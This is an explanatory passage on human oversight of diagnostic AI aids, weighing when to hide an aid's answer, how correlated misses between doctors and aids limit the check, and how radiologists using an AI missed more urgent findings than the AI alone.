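Suppose an aid is right for 950 of 1,000 patients. Based on Le and colleagues' figures, replacing its recommendation with evidence would lead doctors to reject about 10 more of its 50 mistakes, but also about 63 more of its correct answers. This would do more harm than good unless accepting a mistake is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a correct answer.

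Hiding the aid's answer makes more sense when the aid would rule out a dangerous disease than when it would report one, because missing an embolism, for example, is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

The check also helps little if the doctor misses the same patients as the aid. Suppose an aid misses 5% of embolisms and a doctor working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 10 of every 1,000 patients with an embolism, compared with the 50 missed by the aid alone. Someone would have to investigate every disagreement to reduce the misses to 10, and the number would be higher if the same patients were hard for both, as they mostly were in Harada's trial.

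The veterinary radiologists using the AI missed more findings that needed immediate care than the AI did alone. The AI missed 9%, while the radiologists missed 14% when they saw its answers from the start and 15% when they answered first. They may have caught some findings the AI missed, but they must have rejected or overlooked more of those it correctly reported.

A hospital could get more from disagreements between a doctor and the AI by sending them to another doctor instead of leaving the first one to settle them. The radiologists could ask for a colleague's opinion on any finding, but did so for only about 1%. Among those who disagreed with the AI, radiologists who had answered first were less likely to ask. They may have felt less need for a colleague to check their answer because they had already committed to it.
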